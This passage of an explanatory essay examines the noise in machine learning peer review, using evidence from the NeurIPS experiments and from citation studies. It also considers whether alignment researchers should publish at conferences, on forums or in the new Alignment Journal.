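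### Whether reviewers recognize influential papers

Two committees can disagree often and still, on average, favor the better papers. To test this, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 submissions over the following seven years. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak but clearly positive correlation among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

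The correlation may be weaker among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores were normally distributed and alone determined acceptance, a relationship that produced a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would produce about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation was only 0.05, but with just 414 accepted papers, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

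Larger samples give mixed results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers, but a negligible one for NeurIPS. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 for human ratings of 1,000 accepted papers. Reviewers' scores may therefore help predict which accepted papers will be influential, but only slightly.

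Citations are also a poor measure of merit. Papers on fashionable topics or by famous authors get more of them, and a careful result in a small field may get few. A low correlation could mean that reviewers judged badly, or that they valued qualities that don't lead to citations.

Authors may be better than reviewers at spotting their own influential work. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank them, then counted citations over the following 16 months. Papers ranked first averaged 20.0 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Among accepted papers alone, the averages were 27.4 and 13.8. When Su and colleagues instead compared each author's accepted papers by review score, the highest-scoring averaged 25.6 citations and the lowest-scoring 17.6,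 a difference that was not statistically significant.

These rankings are imperfect, since co-authors often disagreed in the NeurIPS survey. Authors may also promote their favorite papers more. Su and colleagues checked that self-citations and early online posting did not explain the result, but the effects of talks and publicity are harder to rule out. Still, an author's view that a rejected paper is their best work is somewhat informative, though their estimate of its chances of acceptance probably is not.

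The ICML data also show that committees' decisions are useful. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, the conference had accepted 15 and rejected seven. Among the papers that authors ranked highest of their own submissions, accepted ones received 2.2 times as many citations as rejected ones, though acceptance itself may have brought them readers. But the most cited paper, with 979 citations, was accepted only as a poster and scored lower than its authors' other submissions.

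#### What happens to rejected papers

Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that the 2014 conference rejected. They found that at least 427, or 34% of all the rejected papers, had been published elsewhere. The true number may be higher, because authors often change a paper's title before resubmitting it.

*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports a bleaker outcome for ICLR, where 71.2% of 24,900 papers rejected between 2017 and 2025 never reappeared, even as preprints. Retitled papers and recent rejections, which authors have had little time to resubmit, may explain some of the difference. Other authors may have given up, and nobody knows how many of the abandoned papers deserved another attempt.

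Among rejected papers that reappeared, borderline rejections again did better, with a median of about nine citations compared with about five for clear rejections. In a smaller group of 280 papers that ICLR rejected once and accepted in a later year, the study's main measure of influence was almost the same as for papers that ICLR had never rejected. These papers were probably better than the typical rejection, since their authors kept trying and got them accepted, but their first rejection did not mean they were worse than papers accepted immediately.

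### Judging researchers by their publications

The main lesson Cortes and Lawrence drew from the experiment was that the field should give less weight to publications at top conferences when it assesses individual researchers. They were especially concerned about those early in their careers, who have few papers, so luck is less likely to average out.

Suppose that many equally good researchers each submit five papers, and every paper has an even chance of acceptance. About 19% will have at most one paper accepted, and another 19% will have at least four accepted. An employer comparing their records would see a large difference in ability where none exists. If each submitted twenty papers, fewer than 1% would have a fifth or less accepted.

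Luck can also reverse a real difference between researchers. If one researcher's papers each have a 60% chance of acceptance and another's have a 40% chance, then after five submissions each, the weaker researcher will have more acceptances 17% of the time and the same number 20% of the time.

Machine learning researcher Colin Raffel made a broader complaint in *Throwback Thursday*, a post written in May 2021 and published five years later (Raffel, 2026). Raffel describes serving on a graduate admissions committee where many applicants already had several papers at top conferences. Faculty were tempted to prefer these applicants, which taught future applicants that they needed publications before starting a doctorate. Raffel adds that the most widely used ranking of computer science departments depends entirely on accepted papers.

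Raffel thinks this reliance on acceptances makes reviewing worse. Outstanding papers are difficult and slow to write, so authors have an incentive to write many middling papers and resubmit each one until it is accepted. A paper with a 50% chance at each conference has an 87.5% chance of acceptance within three attempts. Resubmissions give reviewers more work, and tired reviewers make more random decisions, which strengthens the incentive to resubmit. However, the 2021 experiment, run after Raffel wrote the post, found no sign that decisions had become more random since 2014.

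Raffel's remedy is for anyone judging a researcher to read their papers. Raffel has hired students with no first-author publications and has considered removing conference names from a personal website and CV. But reading papers takes far longer than counting them, and someone who reads a paper for a hiring committee acts as another reviewer. In the 2014 data, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. Employers who follow Raffel's advice would therefore need several readers for each candidate. Otherwise, hiring would depend partly on who happened to read the papers, as conference acceptance does.

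## What the results imply for where alignment research is published

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to human values, have more choice about where to publish than most scientists. They can submit papers to NeurIPS and other machine learning conferences, or post preprints online without waiting for review. Many instead write for LessWrong, an online forum, or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Readers there vote and comment on posts soon after they appear.

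The Alignment Forum's founders saw it partly as an alternative to formal peer review. They said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or journal, but that an online forum could review work faster and more comprehensively (quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki by Pablo, 2022).

The NeurIPS experiments seem to support that choice, since one committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. But people who debate where alignment research belongs rarely mention the experiments. Nanda cites the 2021 results to advise and console authors, not to argue for forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a critical article about how alignment researchers work and publish, does not mention them. How much the experiments matter to the debate depends on which of its arguments are about randomness in peer review.

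### The cost of conferences

People often complain that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Chance rejections lengthen the wait. A good paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference needs two attempts on average, or six months at that pace, and one in four such papers needs at least nine months.

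However, conferences delay a paper's certification more than they delay people reading it. Authors can post a preprint and a forum summary on the day they submit, and Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. The time authors spend is a bigger drawback than the delay. Conference papers have conventions that doctoral students spend a year or more learning, and independent researchers may have nobody to teach them. Aiming for acceptance can also draw researchers away from the questions they consider most important.

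David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has urged alignment researchers outside academia to submit to conferences. According to Transformer, they told him they didn't because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. These reasons would all still apply if two committees always agreed on which papers to accept.

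Other critics say that reviewers lack the right expertise. The organizers of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, argue that machine learning conferences value short-term gains in AI capabilities over conceptual understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. They consider traditional journals slow and often unfamiliar with the problems that motivate alignment research. Rushed reviewing makes decisions noisy, and a shared preference for capabilities also biases them.

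### The case for submitting anyway

Advocates of conferences answer that alignment researchers overlook how publishing helps other people, who can find a result, check it and build on it. These people get most of the benefit, while the author does the work of writing a clear paper and answering reviewers, so an author who weighs only personal gains will publish too little. Independent researchers living on grants are more prone to this error. Universities often have the opposite problem, especially among junior academics, because careers there depend on publications. This gives researchers a reason to chase fashionable topics or split one result into several papers.

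Outside reviewers may also know things that forum readers don't. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of the inner workings of neural networks) reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. The article also cites a warning that most papers claiming AI systems scheme against their users come from a small, tight-knit group at risk of groupthink. Authors who never submit to a conference miss the check that outside reviewers provide, although that check is imperfect. In 2021, one committee sometimes missed closely related earlier work that the other found.

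Some benefits of peer review don't depend on the decision. Langford suggested in Communications of the ACM that even a mostly arbitrary process might show authors how readers misinterpret their work and screen out papers that are actively wrong. He had no evidence for either, but the second fits Cortes and Lawrence's later finding that reviewers were better at recognizing poor papers than good ones. Acceptance is therefore a better sign that a paper meets a basic standard than that it is excellent.

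Even a basic standard can matter to academics and policymakers who cannot judge the work themselves. Krueger has written that certain claims popular on LessWrong lead some established academics to dismiss its users as confident amateurs. Defenders of forums reply that a good blog post can reach more people than a paper, and that researchers can contact the academics they want to influence. Direct contact works for people with a reputation or unusual initiative, but an accepted paper may be an easier introduction for a newcomer.

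### When committees share a blind spot

A bias that every committee shares is worse for an author than noise, and the experiments could not detect such a bias. Suppose a paper on alignment theory is one standard deviation better than the average submission, but every committee sees it as average because it is unfamiliar with the subject. The table compares this paper's prospects with those of an equally good paper that committees judge fairly. It assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, that committees accept 22.7% of papers, and that their scores correlate at 0.586, as in 2021.

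| | Judged fairly | Undervalued by every committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one committee accepts the paper | 51% | 12% |
| Chance that two committees agree | 50% | 79% |
| Chance of acceptance within three attempts | 88% | 32% |

The shared prejudice makes the two committees agree more often, because both usually reject the paper. In an experiment like those at NeurIPS, the prejudice would therefore look like an improvement in consistency. Resubmitting also helps the second paper much less, because prejudice will probably keep it out altogether, while bad luck will probably delay the first paper by some months.

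It is unclear whether conferences undervalue alignment work. Xu and colleagues found gaps between research topics at ICLR, but these don't show how conceptual alignment papers fare. Safety research as a whole has become popular in universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the publication Transformer that it is a "super, super hot topic". Any bias against alignment work is therefore more likely to affect abstract theory than experiments on current models.

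A conference could test this by sending each alignment paper to two ordinary committees and two committees of alignment specialists. If ordinary committees disagreed with specialist ones more often than committees of the same kind disagreed with each other, the choice of reviewers would matter beyond the usual noise. The test would not show which committees were right, because specialists could share a bias toward alignment work and other reviewers could share one against it.

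#### Whether forums do better

Noise in conference acceptance is a reason to publish on forums only if forums are less noisy or less biased, and nobody seems to have measured either. A forum could measure its noise by randomly dividing its readers into two groups, hiding each group's votes from the other, and counting how often one group promoted a post that the other did not.

The result is hard to predict. Early votes affect how many people see a post, which could amplify small chance differences. Readers who share an outlook would vote more consistently, but they could also be more likely to make the same mistakes. According to Transformer, authors who want to join the Alignment Forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider professional alignment work sufficient.

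Forum feedback is also uneven. The Alignment Journal's organizers say that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert scrutiny. But forums have one advantage over conferences, which is that an unlucky post stays online, where readers can find it later. Preprints share this advantage, and authors can post one and still submit to a conference.

### Why consistency is not the goal

Langford pointed out in Communications of the ACM that a conference could easily eliminate all disagreement. It could compute a hash of each file, a string of digits determined entirely by the file's contents, and accept every paper whose hash ends in two binary zeros. Two committees applying this rule would accept the same papers, about a quarter of submissions, so the flip rate would be zero even though the decisions had nothing to do with quality.

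The same caution applies to reviewing by AI. *APRES* measured the consistency of four language models from OpenAI and Google, all since superseded. The researchers had the models review papers using a rubric, then asked a model to choose the better paper in each of up to 20,000 random pairs. They converted these choices into ratings with a method designed for chess players and accepted the highest-rated papers. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees had. Models from different companies agreed less reliably, and some pairs did worse than a random baseline.

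Two models from the same company may agree because both identify good papers or because similar training has given them the same blind spots. Models from different companies agree less, which suggests that shared blind spots, or at least shared preferences, explain part of the agreement. If every model were only detecting quality, it should matter little which company made it.

The models' ratings are more informative than random numbers. *APRES* found that conferences had accepted a larger share of the papers that the models rated highly, and that spotlights and orals were most common near the top of the ratings. But models that imitate human decisions can also reproduce human prejudices.

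The researchers had also searched for a rubric that would predict citations, which tend to favor popular topics. The best version may not have predicted them very well. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.92 influential citations. Papers in the dataset averaged 2.07, so if the test papers were typical, guessing zero every time would have been only slightly worse, with an average error of 2.07.

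In a larger trial at AAAI-26, another AI conference, the organizers gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review with no score or recommendation. According to a survey of such experiments by the Alignment Journal, participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the largest gaps in finding technical errors. The AI was weak at judging novelty and significance, which conceptual alignment papers most need a reviewer to do well. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

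### Venues that rely less on one verdict

Venues could reduce disagreement by asking reviewers only whether a paper's claims are correct, and letting readers decide whether they matter. This would avoid many of the differences in taste that area chairs described in 2021. It would also suit AI reviewers, which are good at finding errors. But committees would still sometimes miss mistakes, and acceptance would mean less, because correct but trivial papers would pass. In conceptual work, experts may also disagree as much about whether an argument is sound as about whether it is important.

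The Alignment Journal has more demanding acceptance criteria. A paper must be correct, advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors direct papers that are merely correct to other venues. They also decline benchmark papers, and evaluations of AI models that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, without sending them to reviewers. Much experimental alignment research will therefore still need conferences or preprints.

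The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers. In plans published in April 2026, its organizers proposed $500 to $2,000 per review, depending on length, quality and speed. Under one possible schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. The organizers expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers per paper, and argued that this was reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

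The organizers had tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where they offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterward. The organizers could not tell how much of the initial speed was due to the payments and how much to the conference deadline. Paying reviewers may make them more careful, but it cannot resolve their disagreements about taste.

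Every paper in the journal will also appear with a review summary (called a "reviewer abstract" in the April plans), in which one reviewer explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. Daniel Herrmann reviewed an ODYSSEY paper on updateless decision theory, a theory of how rational agents should choose. He warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers looking for novel mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, but he still recommended the paper to people interested in the theory. One committee might have accepted such a paper for its ideas and another might have rejected it for its assumptions, but readers of the summary learn about both.

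The journal publishes the summaries only for accepted papers, so it still has to accept or reject each paper. The summaries may be noisy too, because another reviewer might emphasize different faults. The journal could check this with little extra work by asking two reviewers of the same paper to write summaries independently.

#### Specialist reviewers and awards

Langford wondered whether small, focused conferences might be less arbitrary than NeurIPS, whose reviewers disagree about what is important. A specialist journal could also be less arbitrary, but it could turn the field's shared assumptions into acceptance criteria. The Alignment Journal's organizers hope to recruit reviewers from neighboring disciplines, which would reduce that risk. They also let researchers volunteer to review particular papers. Volunteers are likely to read with more interest, but may favor the topic more than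 other experts would. The organizers recognize that volunteers will differ from ordinary reviewers, and editors decide whether to use them.

Awards may be less consistent than acceptances. One suggestion in the April plans was to set a modest bar for acceptance and use awards to mark the best papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, committees agreed least about which papers belonged at the top. If readers and employers look mainly at the journal's awards, those awards could bring back much of the chance that the modest bar was meant to avoid.

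The Alignment Journal is too new to show whether its methods work. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on October 22 that it was open for submissions. That day, its homepage listed no published papers and four under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled. Measuring its consistency would take far more papers, since even the 2014 NeurIPS experiment was too small to give a precise flip rate.
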